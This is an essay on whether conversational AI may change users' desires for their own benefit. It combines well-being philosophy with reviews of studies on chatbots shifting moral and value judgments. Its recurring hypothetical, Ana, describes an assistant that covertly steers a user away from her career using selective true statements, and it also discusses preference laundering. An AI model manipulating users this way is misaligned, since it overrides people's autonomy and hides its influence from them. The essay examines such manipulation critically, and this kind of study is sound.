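# May an AI reshape a person's desires for their own good?

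## What it is to change a person's desires

Developers of conversational AI mostly try to learn what people want and help them get it. But a system that talks with someone every day can also change what that person wants. Some of those changes would be improvements, since many people want things that make them ill, and some would gladly stop wanting them. This raises the question of when, if ever, an AI may change a person's desires for that person's own good instead of serving those desires. Parents, doctors and teachers have always faced a version of this question.

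### Desires, preferences and values

A desire is any state of wanting something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, enjoy the thought of it, keep thinking about it and see tea as a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential to desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories define desire by pleasure, apparent goodness or attention. The dispute matters for anyone trying to change a desire, because one of these effects can change while the others remain. A smoker who stops buying cigarettes but thinks about them all afternoon probably still wants them.

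People want some things for their own sake and others as a means to something else, and they often want the same thing for both reasons. A father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would worry otherwise.

A preference is a desire for one thing over another. Someone can want both tea and coffee and prefer tea. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe a preference in this sense as a comparison between desires, each with its own intensity. An AI could therefore reverse a preference by strengthening one desire without changing the other. But their working definition of "preference" is much wider and includes any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces liking or disliking. In the AI literature, the word is likely to cover most of what people ordinarily call desire.

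People also have desires about their desires. A sleeper woken by a drunken reveller may want to yell at him but also want not to act on that urge. The latter is a second-order desire, which some AI papers call a meta-preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that the power to form such desires is what makes us persons. These desires are not always noble, since the sleeper may only be worried that yelling will lead to rocks hitting the window. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

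A value is a lasting desire that a person endorses and uses to judge their other desires. Someone who values honesty may notice a wish to lie to a colleague and reject it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) places values in the most abstract of four layers, above short-term wants, practical goals and commitments tied to identity. The layers can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a person pursues income to support their family, but the growing demands of work undermine their commitment to the family. Telling an AI to "give people what they want" therefore doesn't specify which layer it should follow.

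### Four ways to help

Suppose a man tells his assistant that he wants a large off-road car. The assistant can satisfy the desire by finding him one at a fair price. It can correct a false belief behind the desire, for example by telling him that the model he thinks is safest for his children did badly in crash tests. It can offer reasons for wanting something else, such as the family holidays the money would pay for, and let him weigh them. Or it can change the desire without appealing to reasons, say by making car listings tedious to browse and putting pictures of cheerful cycling families beside every reply until he no longer wants the car.

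Correcting a belief often looks like changing a person's values even when those values stay the same. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, imagines someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box nearby because they believe it contains some. On learning that the box is empty, the person loses interest in it. Someone watching only the box would conclude that a desire had vanished, but the person still likes chocolate and would want the box again if they learned it had been refilled. This suggests a rough test for real cases, which is to ask whether the old desire would return if the old belief did.

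Ammann argues that any change in a person's desires can be explained by positing a deeper value that stayed fixed, but that an account that fits every change predicts nothing. Her example is Garry, who learns to love poetry. Perhaps he only ever wanted pleasure and has found that poetry supplies it, but knowing that he seeks pleasure does not tell us whether he will take to jazz. The objection is relevant to AI because a company could use this kind of explanation as an excuse. If its assistant had talked a woman out of her life's ambition, the company could reply that she had wanted happiness all along and the assistant had merely shown her a quicker way to get it.

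For Ammann, the mark of a genuine change is that it could have gone another way. Her example is a person who takes honesty to mean not saying false things and later extends it to rule out misleading people by other means. The same person might instead have refined the value by working out which white lies are acceptable. Ammann also argues that such changes are unavoidable, because nobody starts life with a view on every situation they will meet, and new situations force people to form new values. If she is right, people who consult an AI in new situations will often do so when their values could develop in more than one way.

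The line between offering reasons and bypassing them is less clear than the car example suggests. An assistant could give only true and relevant reasons, but choose them all from one side and repeat them every evening in a warm voice. Information can also change a desire without being a reason for the change. News of a friend's death may end someone's taste for parties, although it is no argument against parties. So it is not enough to check that everything the assistant said was true.

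### Intention and benefit

Many changes of desire are unintended. Franklin and colleagues call preference change an externality of behaviour change, meaning a side effect that whoever set out to change the behaviour doesn't take into account. Preferences shape behaviour and are also created by it. For example, a recommender system, the software that picks the next song or video, uses past behaviour to predict what a user will click on. The user plays what it offers, gets used to it and comes to want more of it, and the system then learns from the new clicks. This loop can change a person's tastes a great deal, even though the designers wanted only clicks. Franklin and colleagues add that people tend to prefer what they find easy to do and that their surroundings affect what they like.

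Chatbots may also change people's desires, and in a more intimate way. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) raises the possibility that companion chatbots trained to hold a user's attention could learn by exploration which desires they can call up in that user, and so interfere with how the user's desires form. This mechanism is conjectural, but there is firmer evidence that chatbots can shift values at all. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports experiments in which they did. Once a developer knows that a product changes what people want, even as a side effect, leaving it as it is becomes a decision the developer is responsible for.

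Who benefits from a change in desires is a separate question from whether anyone intended the change. A music service that broadens a listener's taste while trying to get more clicks has done some good by accident. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of the opposite case, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves a user's wishes in a commercially or politically useful direction and then appears to be serving those wishes. Motives can also be mixed. An assistant that encourages a lonely user to enjoy spending time with it may lift the user's mood and keep them subscribed, and the user can't easily tell which result the company wanted.

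In 2022, Franklin and colleagues called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI changes what people want. They complained that the owners of AI systems were already altering users' preferences for their own purposes, while defenders of behavioural techniques claimed to influence only behaviour. They wanted experiments that vary people's skills, actions and surroundings and measure preference itself. They also wanted ethical and legal protocols for such work inside companies, which hold the data and can change an interface quickly.

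Franklin and colleagues' most useful contribution here is probably the "preference-change preference", a preference about how one's preferences form. Someone might be happy to come to like opera but object to subliminal messages as the means. Franklin and colleagues separate preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. Ammann similarly distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change. Franklin and colleagues favour methods that avoid manipulation, are meant to serve the person's interests and help with the person's own goals, but they leave the question of when a change is appropriate to future science.

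Later work has taken up parts of the call. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommenders respect users' autonomy by learning what they want to want. Kanwal and Tran go further, proposing that designers measure and constrain how a person's preferences change over time.

"Nudging" means arranging choices so that people tend to pick what is good for them. The standard defence of it is that it guides people towards goals they already have and does not change their ultimate goals. An AI that reshapes a person's desires for their benefit may change those ultimate goals, so it needs its own justification. The 2022 paper raises this point but gives it less attention than it deserves.

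### The case for and the case against

The case in favour starts from the fact that some desires harm the people who have them, and that all desires form under some influence. Kanwal and Tran collect the evidence. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear the odds of surviving than when they hear the odds of dying, even when the probabilities are identical, so just asking what someone wants can change the answer. Some institutions shape desires on purpose and win praise for it. Schools try to make children care about fairness, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. An AI could not avoid influencing people's desires altogether, and any desires it left alone would still be shaped by advertisers, friends and chance.

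Keeping people as they are has drawbacks too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an assistant that anchors users to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow. An assistant that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to a person's future self. In the paper's simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences left the population worse off. This is modest support for the argument, since the result depends on what the simulation's builders count as being well off.

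A simple objection to this is that anyone allowed to rewrite people's desires can make any treatment welcome. The managers of a care home with bad food could hire a better cook. If they had the means, they could instead get the residents to stop caring about food, which might well be cheaper. A survey would find the residents satisfied either way. Kanwal and Tran, who accept that influence is unavoidable, make the same point about AI. If we look only at whether people get what they say they want, we cannot tell a system that respects them from one that has shaped them into compliance.

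Economists face a related problem, because they often judge how well off people are by what those people choose. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which looks ahead to economies with human-level AI, argues that this measure becomes less reliable when an AI helps to produce the preferences behind the choices. It proposes also considering whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and have some say in running the systems that structure their choices.

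The two arguments do not fully answer each other. The fact that every desire has outside causes does not make any particular influence acceptable, just as the fact that everyone dies does not excuse a killing. A school at least works in the open, and parents can complain to it. The care home example shows that contentment afterwards is not enough to justify changing someone's desires, but it does not show that nobody may ever help another person want something different. The dispute depends on whether there is some standard for a good change that whoever makes the change cannot manufacture.

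### Tom, Leila and Ana

Three invented cases pull the considerations apart.

Tom smokes, and he asks his assistant to help him stop craving cigarettes and come to enjoy running. He has a clear second-order desire to lose one desire and gain another. Correcting his beliefs will not do much, because he already knows what smoking does to him, and he already has enough reasons to change. He probably needs new habits and associations, so he is asking the assistant to change his desires partly by means other than giving him reasons.

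Leila tells her assistant that she never wanted to study, and she has not asked for anything to change. She grew up in a place where girls could not study. If she believes that universities are still closed to her, her case may resemble that of the yellow box, and accurate information about admissions could be enough to bring out a wish she already had. But she may know that she could enrol and still not want to. Her indifference may then be an adaptive preference, one that formed because she had no other option, or she may just as well have felt the same wherever she grew up.

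Ana wants to be a surgeon, but her chances are poor. Her AI assistant predicts that she would be happier wanting less, and starts to steer her away from surgery without telling her. It dwells on the night shifts, answers her questions about surgical training correctly but briefly, and responds more enthusiastically whenever she mentions another career. Everything it tells her is true, and its prediction may be right. If the steering works, Ana will be content with a different life and will think that she simply changed her mind.

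## How far conversational AI already changes what people value

Ana's case assumes that an assistant can shift someone's ambitions without their noticing. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption and found good evidence that talking to an AI changes people's beliefs, and some evidence that it changes their moral judgments. There is little evidence that it changes what they want for their own lives, mainly because few experiments have measured this.

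### Moral judgments

The most direct test of whether chatbots change moral judgments is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong. Fifty-three people, aged 23 on average, read eight one-sentence scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They rated each one from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again.

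In four of the eight rounds the chatbot discussed the scenario and pushed the rating towards the middle of the scale. It argued for leniency if the person had given more than 5 and for strictness if they had given less. In their prompt, the researchers described the chatbot as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach", told it to use questions and comparisons, and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds a second chatbot made small talk, for instance about whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the scenarios again about two weeks later.

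| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk (the same 26 people) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Arguments for strictness moved people by more than a point, and arguments for leniency by about half a point. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoer deserved. The further movement in moral judgments over the two weeks was small enough to be chance, although the paper's abstract describes the shift as growing.

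Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. The inference is weak because the researchers do not report asking participants directly whether they had felt pushed, and someone can notice a push and still find the arguments good. It is also unclear what participants meant when they called a chat about cats convincing.

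Some of the shift may have come from simply thinking about a case for five minutes, since the small talk had nothing to do with the scenarios. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift and found none straight after the small talk. By the two-week follow-up, though, ratings had also fallen for scenarios that people had rated above 5 and never discussed. The immediate effect is therefore better supported than the lasting one.

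The sample was small and came from one university. Ratings of one-sentence scenarios also don't directly measure values, since someone who comes to judge a nepotistic manager less harshly may care about fairness as much as before.

### Value priorities

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly and found a shift that soon faded. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner likes the city you live in now. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about what matters to them.

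Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers had told the models to act as thinking partners, without recommending anything or advocating any value. Compared with the readers, those who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or a third to a half of a standard deviation, and most of it came from values related to getting ahead. It had disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI in the same session.

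Participants rated most things as somewhat more important than before, and getting ahead rose the most. They did not report caring much less about other people. All three models shifted people's ratings in nearly the same direction, and how much someone liked the AI did not predict how much their ratings changed. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the effect.

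A shift that fades within one sitting is probably a change in which values are foremost in someone's mind while they decide, rather than a change in the values themselves. It can still matter, because the decision may outlast it. If Ana fills in an application the same evening, she may be living with the result years later. The experiment also gives developers a reason not to assume that a model instructed to stay neutral will have a neutral effect.

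### Beliefs

The evidence on beliefs is broader. Teng and colleagues cite work by Costello and colleagues in which tailored conversations with GPT-4 lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite Salvi and colleagues, who found GPT-4 more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about its opponents. Biased writing assistants can also shift people's attitudes to social issues. Rahman and colleagues report that most users in such experiments were unaware of the influence and that warnings did not reduce it.

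None of this shows that people's values changed. As with the empty chocolate box, someone who stops believing that doctors are hiding a cure may start wanting treatment while valuing their health as before.

### Ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, unlike these experiments, in which researchers decided what the chatbot would do. The team, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

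The researchers call a value judgment distorted when it does not reflect the person's own values. Those values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly graded the potential for distortion, which they took to be present when users left moral judgments to the AI. They would rate the potential as moderate if a user regularly asked whether they were a good person, and as severe if the user trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. In one typical group of conversations, users asked Claude for a verdict on their partner, Claude called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative", and the users accepted this without much thought of their own.

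Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments. Personal topics carried more risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

The researchers found no conversation in this sample in which a value judgment had demonstrably been distorted. That is only slightly reassuring, because their method could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it in the same conversation. It would miss Ana, who thinks she simply changed her mind. The grades are also rough. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of the human's, but on a four-level scale that still allows much disagreement.

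Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Those with signs of actual distortion got a much lower share, partly because regret was one of the signs. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and they rated whole conversations, not particular replies. Still, users often seem to like having the judgment made for them if they don't come to regret it. This is a problem for any developer who trains models on such ratings.

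### How assistants respond to unusual values

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests what assistants write, not how it affects the people who read it. One of its six tests, "Avoid Value Manipulation", uses 500 invented messages in which a user states a very unusual value and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. For instance, a user who loves palindromes might be choosing between a job at a firm called Otto and a better-paid one elsewhere. The assistant scores well if it accepts the value and helps on those terms, and loses marks if it steers the user towards the money. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, marked the responses.

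The average across 25 models was 42.1%, and the spread was wide:

| Model | Score on avoiding value manipulation |
|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout (Meta) | 66.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (Google) | 65.1% |
| GPT-5 with thinking (OpenAI) | 56.2% |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 53.9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 46.6% |
| Claude-4.1-Opus (Anthropic) | 34.9% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet, October 2024 version (Anthropic) | 14.5% |

Anthropic's models did worst on this test, although they did best across all six. The newest models tested date from August 2025, and developers have since replaced them, so the ranking may no longer hold.

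"Manipulation" is a strong word for what the test measures. An assistant that asks the palindrome lover what the extra money could do for them is openly offering a reason, as most friends would. A low score may reflect frankness as much as manipulation. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to keep politics and the models' safety filters from affecting the results. But wanting to be a surgeon is not an odd value, and Ana's assistant influences her over many conversations, so a test of single replies would miss most of its effect.

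### Personal advice

An assistant would most plausibly change what people want for themselves by giving them advice, and people do act on that advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues ran a trial with 2,302 British adults at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and reported it in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Most of the participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

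Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. In the control group, which had discussed hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed its suggestions. Among those who had discussed a problem, giving the model personal information about the user raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

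The advice did not measurably improve participants' well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, and by the follow-up there was no difference. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. The trial was limited because it relied on people's own reports, covered one conversation with one model, and had no group that went without a chatbot. Chatbots built for counselling may do better.

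People nevertheless think highly of AI advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that experts ranked it above the top-voted answers on Reddit, including on warmth and on whether they would ask again. So advice can be popular and widely followed without doing much lasting good. A company that defends its influence over users by saying it benefits them would need to measure that benefit directly, because satisfaction and compliance are poor substitutes.

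*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They became slightly more willing to take its advice from one session to the next. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots. Two of the three groups also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The third group, whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, remained as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts feels more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. Every group used an AI, so the trial cannot show how much would have changed without one.

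People do not accept everything an AI tells them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted badly justified moral advice. This offers some reassurance, but not much about an assistant like Ana's, which tells her only true things.

Whom to confide in is a real preference about one's own life, and it seems to have changed within a week. But it is a preference about chatbots, formed while using one. None of these trials measured changes in people's ambitions, faith or wish for children. In the British trial, 64.8% of the people who discussed their careers followed the advice, but that doesn't show that their desires changed, because many of them may just have found a better way to get what they already wanted. To test Ana's case properly, researchers would have to record people's ambitions, let them talk to an assistant for months and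 compare them with people who had not. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers assign anyone to an assistant that talks people out of their careers, so the best evidence will probably come from following people who already use an assistant every day.

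## Deciding whether a person with new desires is better off

Suppose Ana's assistant succeeds, and she comes to want a quieter life and gets one. Whether she is better off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts the answers into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life is the happiest one. On desire-based theories, it is the life that best satisfies the person's desires. On objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

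Desire-based theories suit developers who don't want to tell users how to live, since each user's own desires set the standard. A desire counts as satisfied when the thing desired happens, even if the person never finds out. This can count too many desires. Parfit imagines that he meets a stranger with a fatal disease, hopes the stranger recovers, and never hears of him again. If the stranger does recover, that doesn't seem to make Parfit's own life go better, so Parfit considers a version of the theory that counts only desires about one's own life.

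A bigger problem arises when someone can change people's desires. If all that matters is that people have what they want, the care home managers do at least as well by ending the residents' interest in food as by hiring a better cook.

Some philosophers accept, at least in part, that creating a new desire in someone and then satisfying it makes her better off. For example, introducing a friend to a dish she comes to love seems to do her a favour, although she had no desire for it beforehand. Others deny this and hold that helping people means giving them what they already want.

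### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit imagines telling a believer in desire-based theories that he is about to improve their life by injecting them with an addictive drug. From then on, they will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful, but going without it for more than an hour would hurt. Parfit will supply as much as they need, and nothing else in their life will change.

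Theories that Parfit calls summative add up a person's desires, counting satisfied ones as positive and frustrated ones as negative, according to their strength. Suppose that an addict satisfies a craving of strength 5 each morning and has a daily regret of strength 3 about being addicted. On these theories, they gain 2 points a day from something they never asked for and don't enjoy. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes their life better.

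Parfit objects that ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have would exclude too much. Someone in agony wants the agony to stop and would much rather not have that desire. If that desire did not count, the agony would not be bad for them.

Parfit prefers global theories, which count only desires about one's life as a whole, or a part of it considered as a whole. In his addiction example, the person would rather not become an addict and, once addicted, would rather be cured. Satisfying the morning cravings doesn't make the person better off, because those preferences already take the cravings into account. Tom's smoking is a real case of this kind, with lung damage added. On a theory that counts every satisfied craving, each packet makes Tom somewhat better off, but on a global theory it doesn't, because he wants a life without the cravings.

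In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood doubts that the injections could be as neutral as Parfit describes. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. On that view, someone who craves the injection and still wants it while noticing it must be enjoying it, which makes the drug seem more like morning coffee. The person may still wish to be free of the habit, but Heathwood compares that wish to the aversion to innocent pleasures that a strict religious upbringing can leave behind.

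This is a good reply to the drug case as Parfit describes it, but many real cravings bring little enjoyment. For those, an earlier paper, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019), is more useful. It distinguishes merely being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only the attraction matters to well-being. On this view, someone who keeps checking a chatbot without feeling drawn to it gains nothing by doing so.

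Ana is a harder case for global theories than the addict. The addict objects to the addiction both before and after the injection, so it is clear which life they prefer. Ana now prefers a life in which she tries to become a surgeon, but after the steering she would prefer the quieter one.

### Ana's case in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows where the theories disagree. Ana's desire to become a surgeon has a strength of 10, and she has a 20% chance of becoming one. If the assistant steers her, she will instead desire a quieter life with a strength of 6, and she will have a 95% chance of getting it. The assistant could also remove her desire to become a surgeon without replacing it.

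Her present wish has an expected satisfaction of 10 × 0.2 = 2 and an expected frustration of 10 × 0.8 = 8, for a net value of −6. The new wish has an expected satisfaction of 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 and an expected frustration of 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, for a net value of 5.4.

| What counts | Ana keeps her wish | The assistant replaces it | The assistant only removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2 | 5.7 | 0 |
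| Satisfaction minus frustration | −6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Satisfaction minus frustration of her present wish only | −6 | −10 | −10 |

On a summative theory, Ana is much better off if the assistant replaces her wish to become a surgeon. Her chance of becoming one would have to reach 77% before keeping the wish gave her a higher score, or 57% if frustration did not count. The theory also sets no limit on how far the assistant should go in changing her desires. If it could make her want the quieter life with a strength of 60, her score would rise to 54. Giving her a desire for the sun to rise, with a strength of 100 and no risk of disappointment, would raise her score further.

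In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) avoids this result by arguing that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as having no preference. He calls this view antifrustrationism. In one example, someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. It is hard to see how this benefits Kate. On Fehige's view, neither this nor Parfit's injections make a person better off.

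On this view only frustration matters, so replacing Ana's wish is much better than leaving it alone, but removing it is best. An assistant that followed the theory consistently would also remove her other risky desires, until she cared about very little, a condition we usually think should be treated. The theory also implies that a life with every desire satisfied is no better than never having been born, and that a single frustrated desire makes it worse. Fehige accepts this implication, but most people will not.

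Steering Ana is a mistake if we count only her present wish. If she gives up surgery, a desire with a strength of 10 is certain to be frustrated, and −10 is worse than −6. A fuller count would include her other present desires. She may want to be happy, which favours the quieter life, but she may also want nobody to steer her in secret, which counts against steering her.

A more careful version of this approach, which Parfit takes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is based on what a person would want now if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined every outcome. On this version, the assistant should describe the odds, the night shifts and the operating theatre to Ana, then go by what she wants. This works poorly for people who don't care about their own future. A man of 20 might vividly imagine being poor at 70 and still not mind, but saving some money would surely be good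 for him.

### Which desires set the standard

The philosopher Richard Brandt saw a more basic problem. He argued that if a person's desires change over time, the instruction to satisfy them as far as possible does not specify anything definite to maximise. His example was a six-year-old who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. Nobody planning the boy's life would arrange the ride if he no longer wanted it at fifty. But if desires stop counting once a person no longer has them, Ana's wish to be a surgeon will stop counting as soon as the assistant removes it.

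Judging all the alternatives by whatever desires the person ends up with can lead to contradictions. In Parfit's example, he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party and is glad that he did, but he would have been glad of the party had he gone. Each evening would then have been better than the other, which is impossible. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) gives an unhappier example, in which you will wish you were single if you marry and wish you were married if you don't. In Ana's case, this way of judging would justify whatever the assistant did, whether it steered her or left her alone.

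Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, proposes scoring each possible life by the desires the person would have while leading it, and then comparing the scores. If U(A, B) is the score of life A by the desires the person would have in life B, then on this proposal the best life is the one with the highest U(A, A).

Bricker's rule is easy to confuse with a weaker one, which says that A is the best choice if the person leading it prefers it to every alternative, meaning that U(A, A) is at least as high as U(B, A) for every alternative B. Bricker tests the weaker rule on a pill that makes a man the willing slave of a wicked master and also makes him prefer whatever happens to whatever might have happened. Suppose the slave scores his own miserable life at −50 and the free life he gave up at −60. Taking the pill is then the better choice under the weaker rule. But if he would have scored the free life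 at 40 while living it, taking the pill is the worse choice under Bricker's rule, which compares −50 with 40.

Desires can also change within a life, so Bricker averages a person's scores over time. Adding them up would favour longer lives for no good reason. For example, suppose a man has lived for 50 years and could have a 51st, spent in painful decline. Every year, he has rated the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100. The longer life has the higher total, 5,100 to 5,050, even though he has always ranked it lower. Its average is 100, below the shorter life's 101, which matches his ranking.

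Bricker's rule, applied to a change of desires, counts against Ana's ambition. In his example, a would-be philosopher can drive a taxi in New York or take a teaching job in rural Wyoming. He dreads Wyoming, but if he went, he would come to prefer rodeos to symphonies and be far more content than he would be driving a taxi. Bricker thinks he should go. Bykvist likewise concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. On that basis, we should compare the quieter life at 5.4 with the present one at −6 and ignore what Ana now thinks of the quieter life.

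Comparing the scores requires a common scale for the desires Ana has and those she would have, and Bricker admits that he assumes one. The assistant would also have to estimate the strength of a desire that does not yet exist. If frustration counts, the estimate hardly affects the result, because even a new desire with a strength of 1 would score 0.9. If only satisfaction counts, the new desire needs a strength of just over 2 to outscore the old one.

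In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns of a further difficulty. Anyone who holds both that desires determine what is good for us and that preferences determine what is better for us risks incoherence. This might happen with Ana's numbers. Judged by her desires, her present life is bad for her and the quieter life is good, yet she prefers her present life. A life that is bad for her would then be better for her than one that is good.

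### Better lives that people would refuse

Bricker's rule seems to recommend a "complacency pill" that makes people satisfied with their lives whatever happens, and he hesitates over this. He replies that such a sharp break in someone's desires might amount to death, since the satisfied person who woke up might not be the one who took the pill. This may be right about a sudden, total change, but Ana's assistant changes a single ambition gradually.

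Heathwood rules out this reply with a case he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, and you may never see your family again. A drug will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing what you left. The new life will satisfy far more of your desires than the old one would have. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a similar pill and adds that the man who takes it has accurate beliefs about his life, so nobody can object that he is living in an illusion.

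Heathwood accepts that the Brand-New Life would be better for him but says he would turn it down. He does not think this would be irrational, because a rational person does not always have to do what is best for themselves. If he is right, showing that Ana would be better off does not show that she ought to agree to the change, let alone that her assistant may make it without asking her.

Other philosophers dispute that such a change is in the person's interest. Dale Dorsey imagines Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests or take a pill that will make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be a mistake. In his view, the satisfaction of her new preference cannot count in favour of taking the pill, because she will have that preference only if she takes it.

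Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change Your Desires…*, replies that several irrelevant features make the pill look bad. People distrust mind-altering drugs, Faith has held her ambition for a long time, and being an astronaut seems the greater achievement. He therefore imagines Riesen, who is choosing a colour for his house. Riesen prefers white but would prefer grey if he thought about it longer, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that he should choose white at once, which is absurd.

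In another of Heathwood's cases, Steven has severe depression and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. Two drugs would cure him, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. He doesn't care about the weather now, and he will stay in Fargo either way. Clearly he should take the drug that will make him prefer the cold, even though he will have that preference only because he took the drug.

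Steven's case convincingly shows that a created satisfaction can be a real benefit. But Steven has no existing preference that the drug would override, and Riesen has only a mild one. Ana has a strong ambition, and much of what she would lose may be the long commitment and sense of achievement that Heathwood sets aside as distractions.

One could try to keep both intuitions by letting the answer depend on who is asking. When the assistant decides whether to steer Ana, the desires it would create do not count. Once she has them, they count like any others, and her brother does her good by helping her find the quieter life she now wants. This handles both situations, but oddly, her brother could correctly say that the steering had made her life better even though the assistant could have correctly judged beforehand that it would not.

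### Whether a lost desire still counts

The arithmetic so far has mostly left out Ana's old wish once she no longer has it. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, defends a similar view. At 21, Gary wants to live in Japan. By 30 he has lost all interest, and then his employer posts him there for two years. Choo thinks living in Japan does not in itself benefit him, because he gets what he wanted only after he has stopped wanting it.

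Choo does not always require a desire and its object to exist at the same time. For example, Helen sang karaoke as a student without caring how well she sang. At 50 she takes singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, she benefits now. Concurrentism, which Heathwood has defended, denies that she benefits, because the singing was over before the desire began. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, also requires people to be aware that they are getting what they want.

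If missing out works in the same way, Ana loses nothing by not becoming a surgeon once she has stopped wanting to be one, and her score of 5.4 stands. If the old wish still counts in full, we subtract 10 because it is certain to go unfulfilled. That leaves −4.6, which is still a little better than −6. There are also intermediate views, such as Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weight a person's earlier and later selves.

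Bricker would first find out whether the person's earlier desire was conditional on its own persistence. Someone who orders a large dinner may want dessert afterwards, but only if they still feel like it by then. If they lose that desire, there is nothing left to frustrate. Bricker contrasts this with a writer who has spent his life on a masterpiece and, on his deathbed, stops caring about posthumous fame. If asked in his youth whether his dying self should decide about publication, he would probably have said "definitely not". Bricker thinks that earlier wish still has weight.

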